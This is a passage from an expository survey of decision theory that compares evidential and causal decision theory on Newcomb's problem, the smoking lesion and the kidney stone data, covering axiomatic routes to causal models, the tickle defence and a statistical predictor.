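The derivation above takes the causal graph as given. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, instead start with decision models, which assign each act a probability distribution over outcomes without further causal assumptions. They then ask what could justify treating acts as interventions. In a decision model, the counterpart of the exogeneity axiom is the requirement that s have the same probability under every act.

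Another approach derives the graph from the agent's preferences. It follows Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Schenone's *Causality* (2017) adds interventions to Savage's framework. The decision-maker first chooses a policy that sets some variables, then bets on the rest, which are left to nature. In one example, an econometrician bets on whether a Mr. Kane earns more than $100,000 a year. She may bet differently after observing that he earned a degree than after forcing him to get one, and her bets under each policy reveal her beliefs under that policy.

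This gives Schenone a definition of cause that does not mention graphs. Education causes earnings, for a given decision-maker, if intervening on education changes how she would bet on earnings while she holds every other variable fixed. Four background assumptions come with it:

- She maximises expected utility under every policy.
- No combination of values has probability zero.
- Policies do not change her tastes.
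- The model omits no common cause, though it may include a placeholder for one she cannot name.

Schenone's Axiom 1 excludes causal cycles. Axiom 2 requires a variable's causes to remain informative about it even when the decision-maker has observed or set some of its other causes. Axiom 3 requires two variables to be independent given their causes if neither causes the other. Schenone proves that, under the background assumptions, these three axioms hold exactly when an acyclic graph represents the decision-maker's beliefs under every policy. The graph is unique, and its arrows are the causal relations just defined.

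That result is limited because it does not relate the probabilities under one policy to those under another. Axiom 4 adds this relation. If someone knows the values of all the direct causes of a variable, the axiom requires her beliefs about that variable to be the same whether she observed those values or set them, and intervening on variables that are not causes tells her nothing more about it. Schenone's second theorem is that the four axioms together are equivalent to having beliefs under interventions that match Pearl's do-probabilities.

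The exogeneity axiom for the Newcomb graph follows from Axiom 4. The disposition has no causes in the graph, so intervening on the act does not change its distribution, and P(c|do(a)) = P(c). The prediction's only cause is the disposition, so P(s|do(a), c) = P(s|c). Averaging over dispositions gives P(s|do(a)) = P(s).

Axioms 1 to 3 do not guarantee exogeneity. Suppose the payoff is slightly random, so that no combination of values is impossible. An agent could satisfy these axioms and yet, after forcing A=1 and nothing else, believe in a one-boxing disposition as strongly as if they had only observed A=1. The definition of cause does not rule out such beliefs because it covers only interventions that fix all the other variables. In Pearl's framework, the exogeneity axiom is a theorem because the do-operator has Axiom 4 built in, so each variable responds to the values of its causes in the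 same way however those values came about.

Axiom 4 is easy to accept when the econometrician intervenes on Mr. Kane. Schenone treats the "decision-maker" as a researcher's statistical model and offers the axioms as norms for such models. In Newcomb's problem, though, the variable the agent sets is their own act. Someone could accept Axiom 4 for every intervention from outside and still doubt that their own choice counts as such an intervention.

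### Reading a causal model off choices

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, also arrive at Pearl's models, but they represent causation by equations instead of conditional independence. Factors outside the model determine the exogenous variables, and the equations determine the endogenous variables from the exogenous ones and from one another. An agent can intervene only on endogenous variables. Interest rates are therefore endogenous in a model of the Federal Reserve's decision to change them, but exogenous in a model of a company deciding whether to borrow at the current rate.

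The agent has preferences among interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow a million dollars". Halpern and Piermont infer the equations from cases of indifference. Suppose that, in some fully described circumstances, the agent is indifferent between setting only Y to y and also setting Z to z. Then we can model the agent as believing that setting Y to y makes Z equal z, since the extra intervention changes nothing that matters to them.

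Five axioms make this work. The cancellation axiom is a consistency condition on lists of actions that come to the same interventions in every circumstance, and it allows expected utility to be a sum over circumstances. The others require that:

- The agent is certain about the equations.
- Every variable has some value after an intervention.
- Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing.
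- Causal influence never runs in a circle.

Halpern and Piermont prove that an agent satisfies all five conditions if and only if the agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility, using some causal model, a probability for each setting of the exogenous variables, and a utility for each outcome.

In that representation, the exogenous variables have the same probabilities whatever the agent does. Intervening on the act also doesn't change the equations for variables the act does not affect. The exogeneity axiom therefore holds in every model of this kind.

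Suppose a one-boxer satisfies the five axioms, prefers more money to less, and would rather set A=1 than A=2. If their act had no influence on the prediction, setting A=2 would bring $1,000 more in every circumstance, and they would prefer that. So in any model that represents their preferences, the act must influence the prediction. One-boxers usually deny such an influence. To keep that position, they must either violate one of the axioms or deny that they are choosing between interventions.

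Halpern and Piermont show that an agent's preferences determine a single causal model exactly when a stronger form of their second listed condition holds. For each intervention, each remaining variable must have only one value for which the agent is indifferent between also setting the variable to that value and leaving it alone. An agent who cares only about money fails this condition in Newcomb's problem if the disposition is one of the variables they could set. Once the act and the prediction are fixed, the disposition does not affect the payoff, so the agent would be indifferent about its value and several causal models would fit the same preferences.

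### Variables that do not respond to a decision

Pearl starts from the idea of an intervention that changes one variable directly and others only through it. In 1995, Heckerman and Shachter objected in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* that we already need causal knowledge to recognise such an intervention. Suppose we want to learn how wealth affects happiness, and we give someone a large sum of money but tell them it is stolen. This is an intervention on wealth alone if the person doesn't mind where money comes from, but for most people it also affects happiness directly.

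Heckerman and Shachter therefore start from Savage's acts, states of the world, and consequences, where an act and a state together determine the consequence. A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in every possible state, it would have the same value whichever act the agent chose. In Newcomb's problem, two acts and two predictions allow four states. In two of them, the prediction is the same whatever the agent does, either one box or both boxes. In the other two, the prediction varies with the act, and is either right for both acts or wrong for both. Calling the prediction unresponsive means treating these last two states as impossible.

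The definition of cause uses a further notion, that of a variable being unresponsive to a decision "in states limited by" other variables. Suppose a doctor decides whether to recommend a treatment, and we believe the recommendation can affect whether the patient recovers, but only by changing whether the patient takes the treatment. Recovery is then unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by taking the treatment, which means that if the patient would make the same choice about treatment whatever the doctor recommended, the outcome would also be the same. A cause of a variable, relative to a decision, is a smallest set of variables for which this holds, so taking the treatment is a cause of recovery.

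On this definition, what causes what depends on the decisions available. The patient's genotype has no cause relative to the doctor's recommendation, but it has one if gene therapy is an option. A person's sex may be a cause of breast cancer relative to genetic surgery at conception but not relative to an operation at birth. Heckerman (2013), in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, considers this an advantage because a decision-maker does not have to find a causal explanation for every correlation. Relative to the choice of boxes, the prediction has no cause, so the agent does not have to work out what the predictor detected.

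The corresponding graphs are influence diagrams, which decision analysts have used since long before Pearl's work on causation. They draw decisions as rectangles and uncertain variables as ovals. An arrow into an oval represents a probabilistic dependence, but an arrow into a rectangle means that the agent will know the value of the variable where the arrow starts before deciding. An influence diagram is causal if every variable that has no directed path from the decision is unresponsive to the decision. An arrow from disposition to act would therefore mean that the players know their disposition when they choose. The diagram cannot show the disposition as an unknown cause of the decision, so decisions are uncaused by convention.

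Shachter and Heckerman use these definitions in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* to reconstruct Pearl's models. They define an atomic intervention as a decision that works like I_A and affects everything else only through the variable it sets. If every variable in a graph has an atomic intervention, and each variable's parents together with that intervention are a cause of it, then Pearl's equations follow. They call these assumptions "quite strong". For example, a software upgrade meant to fix bugs may introduce new ones, and so affect the system's quality in more ways than intended.

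Shachter and Heckerman also write that a variable unresponsive to a decision is independent of it, but that an independent variable may still be responsive. A drug that cures the half of patients who would otherwise stay ill and prevents the other half from recovering changes everyone's outcome, yet the recovery rate stays at 50%. So P(s|do(a)) = P(s) can hold even when s is an effect of a.

The prediction is unresponsive to the decision if, in each state, it would be the same under either act. To conclude that it is also independent of the decision, we have to assume that each state has the same probability under both acts. Under EDT, that assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, since taking one box is evidence that the actual state is one in which the predictor expected it. An influence diagram cannot represent this evidence, because it assigns probabilities only to the uncertain variables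 and treats the decision as a free choice.

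## When conditioning and intervening recommend different acts

Suppose the act has no influence on S. CDT then weights each outcome by P(s) and EDT weights it by P(s|a), so for any act we can subtract one expected utility from the other:

Σ_s P(s|a) × U(a, s) − Σ_s P(s) × U(a, s) = Σ_s [P(s|a) − P(s)] × U(a, s)

Call this the gap for act a. When S has only two values, the two brackets are equal and opposite, and the gap becomes a product:

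gap(a) = [P(S=1|a) − P(S=1)] × [U(a, 1) − U(a, 2)]

The first factor is the evidence the act gives about the state. The second is how much the state matters to someone who has chosen that act. If either factor is zero, EDT and CDT give the act the same value.

A choice depends on how the acts compare, so we also need the difference between their gaps. EDT's margin in favour of one act over another equals CDT's margin plus that difference:

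EDT's margin for A=1 over A=2 = CDT's margin + gap(A=1) − gap(A=2)

If both gaps are zero, the two theories assign the same values and recommend the same act. If either gap is nonzero, the theories assign different values, but the ranking reverses only if the difference between the gaps favors the act CDT ranks lower and is larger than CDT's margin.

People use "Newcomb-like" for problems where conditional and interventional probabilities differ and also for problems where the recommended acts differ, which has caused some confusion. In the discussion under a forum post, *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?*, one participant rejected a claim that was true on the first definition and false on the second. But Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, points out that wherever the probabilities differ, a suitable choice of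 utilities will make the theories recommend different acts. Such a case needs a valuable state that is more probable given one act than given another, and a bonus for the other act that is slightly smaller than the expected utility the higher probability adds.

### The standard example

It helps to have one version of Newcomb's problem with every probability filled in, which we can call the standard example. Half of the players have a one-boxing disposition (C=1) and half have a two-boxing disposition (C=2). A player's act matches their disposition with probability 0.9, and the prediction matches it with probability 0.95. Given the disposition, act and prediction are independent, as the common-cause graph requires. Among 10,000 players we would expect these numbers:

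| Disposition and act | Million in the box (S=1) | Box empty (S=2) |
|---|---|---|
| C=1, takes one box | 4,275 | 225 |
| C=2, takes one box | 25 | 475 |
| C=1, takes both | 475 | 25 |
| C=2, takes both | 225 | 4,275 |

Of the 5,000 players who take one box, 4,300 find the million, so P(S=1|A=1) = 0.86. Of the 5,000 who take both, 700 find it, so P(S=1|A=2) = 0.14. Conditioning therefore gives

EU(A=1) = 0.86 × $1,000,000 + 0.14 × $0 = $860,000

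EU(A=2) = 0.14 × $1,001,000 + 0.86 × $1,000 = $141,000

The million is in half of all the boxes, so P(S=1) = 0.5. Intervening gives

EU(do(A=1)) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

EU(do(A=2)) = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

The gap is +$360,000 for taking one box and −$360,000 for taking both. CDT favours taking both boxes by $1,000, but adding each gap to CDT's value for that act favours taking one box by $719,000.

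The first pair of figures is what the players who chose each act won on average. The second is what the players would win on average if someone made them all take one box, or all take both, after the predictor had filled all 10,000 boxes. Intervening on the players' dispositions before the predictor examined them would give different figures again.

The predictor reads dispositions with 95% accuracy but gets only 86% of acts right, because one player in ten acts out of character. With equal numbers of each disposition, the difference between the two conditional probabilities is a product with one factor for each arrow out of C:

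P(S=1|A=1) − P(S=1|A=2) = (2 × 0.9 − 1) × (2 × 0.95 − 1) = 0.72

If either 0.9 or 0.95 fell to 0.5, the correlation would vanish.

CDT's margin of $1,000 does not depend on how many players have each disposition. Write q for P(S=1). Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000q under an intervention, and taking both is worth

$1,001,000q + $1,000(1 − q) = $1,000,000q + $1,000

Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one for every q, so the recommendation stays the same even though q may change while the agent deliberates. As players in the standard example become surer that they will take both boxes, the probability they give to S=1 should fall from 0.5 towards 0.14. CDT's values then fall towards $140,000 for one box and $141,000 for both.

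CDT agents who have just taken both boxes but not looked inside should accordingly expect about $141,000. One question in the forum post is whether people who side with CDT really think this way. Many would say that a patient should see a doctor even though patients who see one are more often ill. But once in the waiting room themselves, they might refuse to bet on being ill at the odds this correlation implies. If so, they don't believe the correlation applies to them, and their verdict concerns a case where P(s|a) = P(s). That would make the doctor example, and perhaps the smoking lesion, weaker evidence for CDT than it seems. It would not affect Newcomb's problem for anyone who accepts the predictor's record.

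### How accurate the predictor has to be

By conditioning, one box is worth $1,000,000 × P(S=1|A=1) and both are worth $1,000,000 × P(S=1|A=2) + $1,000. EDT therefore recommends one box exactly when

P(S=1|A=1) − P(S=1|A=2) > 0.001

The 0.001 is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, and Sjölander derives the same condition for prizes of any size. If the predictor is right with probability R about each group of players, the difference is R − (1 − R), so the theories disagree when R exceeds 0.5005.

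| Accuracy R | One box, by conditioning | Both boxes, by conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.86 | $860,000 | $141,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had already stated this threshold without assuming equal accuracy for the two acts. He averaged the probabilities of a correct prediction given each act and required the result to exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the prizes. This average gives both acts equal weight however many people choose them, so it can differ greatly from the predictor's overall success rate. Suppose 99% of players take both boxes and the predictor forecasts "both" every time. It is right 99% of the time, but Lewis's average is 0.5, and a player's choice is no evidence of what was predicted. Isaac Levi argued in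 1975 that Newcomb's problem has no determinate answer if we know only that the predictor is usually right. Neal avoids this difficulty by requiring equal accuracy for both groups.

Nozick thought that people would disagree only when the predictor was almost certain to be right, and he presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this and expects that many people would still take one. EDT recommends one box at 0.6, since its expected payoff is $199,000 higher. Anyone who takes both boxes at 0.6 and one box at 0.99 is following neither EDT nor CDT, because EDT recommends one box at any accuracy above 0.5005 and CDT always recommends both. Neal does think high accuracy is useful for leaving players less room to regard themselves as exceptions to the predictor's record.

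The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the large prize is ten times the small one, R has to exceed 0.55 for the theories to disagree. With the correlation in the standard example, they disagree if the opaque box may hold more than about $1,389, which is $1,000 divided by 0.72. In Cavalcanti's version of the smoking lesion, 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get cancer, cancer costs 100 units of utility, and smoking is worth 1. Conditioning gives an expected utility of −19 for smoking and −2 for not smoking. With these payoffs, EDT recommends against smoking if the cancer rate is more than one percentage point higher among smokers, and here it is eighteen points higher.

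Lewis used the low threshold to argue that Newcomb's problem is common in real life. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people separately choose whether to cooperate, and each does better by not cooperating whatever the other does. If the two think somewhat alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's, much as a choice of boxes is evidence about the prediction. Lewis set the payoffs so that the threshold was again 50.05%, which even two people who don't think very much alike could meet.

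With other payoffs, the correlation must be stronger for EDT and CDT to disagree. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two prisoners who both confess serve five years each, and two who both stay silent serve one. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight. Let m be the probability that the partner makes the same choice. Conditioning on the prisoner's own choice gives an expected sentence of 5m years for confessing and m + 8(1 − m) for staying silent, so EDT recommends silence only if m is above two thirds. At the textbook's figure of 80%, the expected sentence is 4 years for confessing and 2.4 for staying silent. CDT recommends confessing at any m, but the number of years saved now depends on the partner's choice. Confessing saves three years if the partner confesses and one if the partner stays silent.

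### When the two theories agree

EDT and CDT can recommend the same act while assigning it very different values. Suppose the prediction in the standard example matches the disposition with probability 0.05 instead of 0.95. Conditioning on the act now gives an expected payoff of $140,000 for one box and $861,000 for both. CDT's values are still $500,000 and $501,000, so both theories recommend taking both boxes.

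The values themselves agree if no back-door path from the act to the agent's utility is open, because Rule 2 then applies. We can close the path in the standard example by letting the players toss a fair coin to choose. Half of each group then finds the million, and conditioning gives $500,000 and $501,000, as intervening does. The act may still have effects of its own, as in the textbook's example of a student who has a 90% chance of passing an exam after studying and a 20% chance otherwise. The student's utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without study and −2 for failing without it. If nothing else links studying with passing, conditioning and intervening both give 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

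Observing every common cause also closes the path. If a player is told that C=1, the probability of the million is 0.95 whichever act the player chooses, and both theories value taking one box at $950,000 and taking two at $951,000. For C=2 the figures are $50,000 and $51,000. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, notes that smokers in the lesion case could observe a variable between the gene and the act, such as an urge to smoke, equally well in place of the gene itself. Agents may not be able to observe their own dispositions in this way, however. Observing C alone would also not be enough if the predictor used a second trait that influences the choice, because the act and the prediction would still be correlated.

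Sometimes the common cause is an ordinary fact that the agent already knows. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. Before she chooses, she can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty, and her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes here, so this is not really a Newcomb problem, although the story is meant to embarrass two-boxers because she leaves with only $1,000.

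If the agent can see the prediction itself, that blocks the path too. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Once the player can see whether the million is there, the choice provides no further evidence about it, and EDT joins CDT in taking both boxes. The textbook gives an odd consequence of this agreement as an exercise. Suppose the predictor is 95% accurate and threatens to reveal the opaque box's contents unless the player pays £100,000. EDT agents foresee that they would take both boxes after looking, and that players who take both can expect only £51,000. If they pay and then take only the opaque box, they can expect £850,000. EDT therefore recommends paying to avoid free information. CDT agents would take both boxes with or without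 the information, so they have no reason to pay.

A correlation also makes no difference if the agent's utility does not depend on the correlated variable. If the predictor in the standard example only wrote its forecast in a notebook, and a coin toss decided whether the million went into the box, the choice would still be good evidence about the forecast, with probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14. But U(a, s) would be the same for both values of s, and the gap would be zero because the brackets in the formula sum to zero. If the lesion caused green eyes instead of cancer, smoking would be evidence of green eyes, but a smoker who did not care about eye colour could ignore the correlation.

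Every real decision has causes, and some of those causes probably influence things the agent cares about. The forum discussion suggests why this seldom matters. If you raise your hand now, the world a year ago must have been in a state that led to that, and that state also affects your welfare today. But you have no idea whether the histories in which you raise your hand are better for you than the ones in which you don't, so your probabilities for good and bad outcomes are the same whichever act you condition on.

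### When the act causes part of the correlation

So far the act has had either no influence on the correlated variable or no common cause with it. Often it has both an influence and a common cause, as in Sjölander's version of the lesion problem, where smoking does some harm. P(s|do(a)) then no longer equals P(s), and the gap becomes

Σ_s [P(s|a) − P(s|do(a))] × U(a, s)

To calculate it, we have to separate what smoking does to the risk of cancer from what it reveals about the risk. If the records show who has the lesion, we can use a back-door adjustment:

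P(s|do(a)) = Σ_c P(s|a, c) × P(c)

We compare smokers with non-smokers among people who have the lesion, make the same comparison among people who don't, and average the two, weighting each by P(c), the share of the whole population with that lesion status. Conditioning would weight by P(c|a) instead, the share among people who choose act a.

Suppose half the population has the lesion, and that 80% of those people smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. Their cancer rates are as follows:

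| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 50% | 40% |
| Without the lesion | 20% | 10% |
| By conditioning | 44% | 16% |
| By intervening | 35% | 25% |

Smoking adds ten percentage points to the cancer risk in either group. In the raw figures, the cancer rate is 28 points higher among smokers, and the other 18 points arise because most smokers have the lesion. If cancer lowers utility by 100 units, the difference in risk lowers the expected utility of smoking, relative to quitting, by 10 units under CDT and 28 under EDT. Both theories recommend quitting if smoking is worth 5 units to someone, and smoking if it is worth 30. They disagree if it is worth between 10 and 28 units. At 20 units, for example, the expected utilities of smoking and quitting are −15 and −25 under CDT, but −24 and −16 under EDT.

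The smoking case also shows why the adjustment must leave out descendants of the act. If we also adjusted for tar in the lungs, we would compare smokers with non-smokers who had the same amount of tar, and smoking would look harmless if it causes cancer only through tar. *Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making* (2026) extends the back-door criterion to decisions with several parts, where the variables we adjust for must block the back-door paths between each part and each outcome.

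An agent may also care about several outcomes, of which the act influences only some. Let T be an outcome that the act influences and S one that it does not, with C as their only common cause. Cavalcanti's rule for such cases, in the notation used here, is

P(t, s|do(a)) = Σ_c P(c) × P(t|a, c) × P(s|c)

The act appears only in the factor for T. Calculating the probabilities of T and S separately and multiplying them would be a mistake, because the disposition still links T and S. If the lesion makes both bronchitis and cancer more likely, and smoking contributes only to bronchitis, people who get one disease are more likely to get the other, even under an intervention on smoking. This affects the decision if having both diseases is worse than the sum of having each alone.

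A well-known set of medical records shows how far an adjustment can change the answer. Charig and colleagues published figures in 1986 for two kidney stone treatments, each given to 350 patients. One was open surgery, and the other removed the stones through a small puncture. The raw success rates favour the puncture. As *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) explains, doctors knew the size of the stones and tended to use the milder treatment on small ones, which are easier to cure. The figures by stone size come from *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023):

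| | Open surgery | Puncture | Share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% of 87 | 87% of 270 | 51% |
| Large stones | 73% of 263 | 69% of 80 | 49% |
| All patients, as recorded | 78% | 83% | |
| All patients, adjusted for size | 83% | 78% | |

Surgery does better on both kinds of stone. Averaging each treatment's success rates across stone sizes, using the weights in the last column, almost exactly swaps the two overall rates. Whether this adjustment is correct depends on the causal graph. It is correct here because stone size influenced the choice of treatment and not the other way round. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) draws several graphs for the same data and argues that only causal knowledge can decide between them.

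These records, like Pearl's example of patients who avoid the doctor, count against an agent who relies on population figures alone, rather than against EDT. A doctor who knows the size of a patient's stones will condition on it and choose surgery on either theory. A doctor who cannot find out the size cannot let it influence the choice, so choosing the puncture is not evidence of a small stone for this doctor, and conditioning gives the adjusted rates. The smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem are harder for EDT because the correlation is stipulated to hold for the agent's own choice, even after the agent has taken account of everything they know.

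## Whether self-knowledge removes the correlation

Some defenders of EDT doubt that a thoughtful agent could ever be in that position. A lesion that makes people smoke presumably works by giving them a craving, and people notice their cravings. Someone who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and choosing to smoke adds no more. Given the craving, the probability of cancer is the same whether or not the agent smokes, so EDT recommends smoking because it is pleasant. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire.

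On the graph, the craving T lies between the disposition and the act (C → T → A). Conditioning on T blocks the back-door path, so Rule 2 applies and P(s|a, t) equals P(s|do(a), t). EDT and CDT therefore agree in the standard example even if players aren't told their disposition. Suppose that each disposition produces a matching inclination nine times in ten, and that players almost always act on their inclination. A player who feels inclined to take one box then has a 0.86 chance of finding the million whichever act they choose, so EDT values one box at $860,000 and both at $861,000.

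In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has such a signal. He reasoned that any common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best, so agents who know their own beliefs and desires know everything about the common cause that bears on their choice. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains that Eells called a proposition about these attitudes a "metatickle". Stern credits Huw Price with arguing similarly in 1986 that agents who condition on all their evidence should stop regarding their choice as correlated with the prediction.

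### Causes the agent does not notice

Stern gives a counterexample in which the predictor considers both the player's inclination and whether the player will follow through on it. Another trait, such as steadiness, then influences both the act and the prediction, and knowing the inclination does not block the path through that trait. Suppose that, among players inclined to take one box, the predictor foresees 80% of changes of mind and wrongly expects a change from 10% of those who stick to their inclination. A player who knows they have this inclination will find the million with probability 0.9 if they follow it and 0.2 if they don't. EDT values one box at $900,000 and both at $201,000, so it again disagrees with CDT.

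The common cause might also influence which decision theory people follow. Neal imagines a society in which everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, because a trial that assigned people to smoke or abstain found no difference in cancer rates. Smokers still get cancer more often than people who choose not to smoke. Since everyone has the same beliefs and desires, the lesion must affect how people reason from them, and those who have it feel no distinctive craving.

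Arif Ahmed, who defended EDT in a 2014 book, considers it absurd that the lesion could work through people's decision theory, because a lesion that promotes smoking would do so even among people who have never heard that smoking is evidence of anything. Neal accepts this argument for the usual story but not for one in which everybody knows the facts. Eells objected instead that rational people all use the correct decision rule, whatever lesions they have. Neal replies that this assumes none of them makes mistakes about decision theory, which is hard to believe after decades of disagreement. If all players were perfectly rational, they would also all choose alike, and predicting them would be trivial.

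The tickle defence therefore keeps EDT from recommending the wrong act in the ordinary smoking story. But as Ahmed himself remarks, someone who can feel the tickle is not in a real smoking lesion problem. The defence does not settle what to do when there is no tickle.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, also start from the player's psychology but defend taking one box. They argue that a rational choice must cohere with the beliefs, desires and dispositions that the predictor examined, so the interview and the choice belong to a single process. They compare this process to a golf swing, in which the follow-through comes after the ball has left, but a golfer who plans to omit it will hit the ball badly. The analogy fits players who form a plan before the interview, since the plan can influence the prediction. It is less convincing for players who start deliberating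 once the boxes are full, and Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach quite a different conclusion.

### Learning from one's own deliberation

Supporters of the tickle defence can reply to Stern's example that agents learn more about themselves as they deliberate. Shortly before acting, a player knows both their first inclination and whether they are about to follow it. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the best-known version of EDT, held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation. When deliberation starts, the choice may be evidence about the prediction, but by the end the agent already has that evidence.

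Brian Skyrms tested this idea with a model of deliberation. The agent's current probability of taking both boxes, x, rises while taking both has the higher conditional expected utility and falls while taking one box does. The correlation between act and prediction shrinks to zero as x approaches 0 or 1, because an agent who is nearly certain what they will do learns little from doing it.

Suppose the difference between P(S=1|A=1) and P(S=1|A=2) is 2.88 × x × (1 − x), where x is the agent's probability of taking both boxes. This gives the standard example's 0.72 when the agent is undecided. EDT favours one box while the difference is above 0.001, so an undecided agent moves towards one box. When x has fallen to about 0.035%, the difference is 0.001 and the two acts are equally good. If x falls further, taking both becomes better and x rises again. The agent therefore stays there, almost sure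 of taking one box but with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". Only agents who begin more than 99.96% sure of taking both boxes end up certain to do so.

Eells replied that agents also feel some urgency to decide, which keeps them from staying undecided. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of the preferences EDT works with, so Eells was in effect proposing a new decision theory. Huttegger instead assumes that the correlation fades as deliberation goes on, even if the agent remains undecided, and does not return once it is gone. The agent may lean towards one box at first, but the lean reverses when the correlation becomes small enough, and deliberation ends with the agent certain to take both. Huttegger concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only when agents expect not to be fully effective.

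This repairs Skyrms's model, but it assumes that the correlation fades, which critics of the tickle defence deny. Whether it fades depends on what the predictor detects. A player can learn by thinking that they are about to change their mind, but not that they have a trait that acts only on the final step from preference to action. Even if the correlation does fade, EDT recommends taking one box while it remains substantial, so an agent who has to choose early in the process will still get that advice.

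### A predictor that works from statistics

Ahmed wrote that Newcomb's problem describes a situation that "never has faced and never will face any real person". In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez argued that none of the real-life examples proposed by then was genuine. He challenged anyone who disagreed to describe a case in full and explain how a rational agent could come to have the conditional probabilities it requires. Neal takes up this challenge. Condition (i) in the August 2026 paper is that the predictor is right with the same probability R about one-boxers and two-boxers. Condition (k) is that nothing else a participant knows changes that probability. Both are familiar from the first description of the problem. Condition (j) adds that participants know the setup, including R, on evidence so strong that they ignore the possibility of error.

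The tickle defence says agents will violate condition (k). Neal allows small departures from R and gives a clear example of a violation. Suppose half the participants use a random device that picks one box with probability 0.8, and the other half use one that picks it with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart will be right 80% of the time. But participants know which device they are using, so they already know, before the device picks an act, what the predictor expected.

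Neal's predictor sorts people into categories, such as those born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. It then predicts each person's choice from how often people in their category take one box. To find these rates, the experimenters put a sample of people through what looks like a real Newcomb problem and lie to them about the predictor's accuracy. They repeat this with other values of R until predictions based on the categories can achieve the accuracy they announce.

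Suppose 80% of the population belongs to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belongs to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always expects the majority choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both groups, it can predict one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77.0% of each group. In an example with three categories, the predictor reaches 70.7%. In another example, the only one-boxers are 40% of a category that contains a tenth of the population, and the predictor reaches 94.1%. All these figures are far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT start to disagree.

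There is also a little experimental evidence. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the session, and 65% of them took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted, from those answers, the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

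### How much a participant can know

If participants know their own category and how the predictor treats it, they learn nothing more about the opaque box from their choice. Participants who know their category but not how its members choose can treat their own choice as a sample of one. Taking one box makes it more probable that people in their category usually do so, and therefore that the predictor expected it.

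Neal calculates what participants should believe in several such cases when R is 0.7. The last column of the table also gives P(S=1|A=1) − P(S=1|A=2), which equals the sum of the two probabilities of a correct prediction, minus 1.

| What the participant knows | P(correct) after taking one box | P(correct) after taking both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor's whole method, but not their own category | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
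| Their category, which is one of two equally common ones | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| Their category, which contains 80% of people | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.434 |
| Their category, which contains 20% of people | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.262 |
| Their category (one of two equally common ones) and a private trait that 20% of people share | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.124 |
| Their category, which contains 20% of people, with a prior expectation that most people take both boxes | 0.769 | 0.287 | 0.056 |

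Condition (k) holds exactly in the first two rows and fails in the others, badly in the last. But EDT recommends taking one box whenever the difference exceeds 0.001, so it disagrees with CDT in every row. Even in the last row, the expected value it assigns is $769,000 for one box and $714,000 for both. Self-knowledge can therefore greatly weaken the correlation without making EDT and CDT agree.

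Real participants know much more about themselves than one private trait. A participant who thinks of an unusual argument for taking both boxes may doubt that the predictor foresaw it. Neal suggests that the predictor could keep its categories secret or make them narrow, but concedes that whether condition (k) would hold in practice is an empirical question, which nobody is likely to settle given the cost and deception involved. Ahmed may therefore be right that nobody will ever face the problem. But Bermúdez's challenge has a good answer, because the cases are fully described and the participants' probabilities follow from ordinary statistical reasoning.

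### The argument for taking both boxes

Neal then argues that participants should take both boxes, using an impersonal version of the problem. The predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, based on what most of the population does. Participants know only that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, and they consider both equally likely. If R is 0.8 and they see themselves as typical, their choice matches the majority's with probability 0.8. Under EDT, taking one box is then worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000.

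But all the participants face the same prediction, so if one finds the million, they all do. Two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population. Neal concludes that one-boxers can no longer argue that their choice makes people rich.

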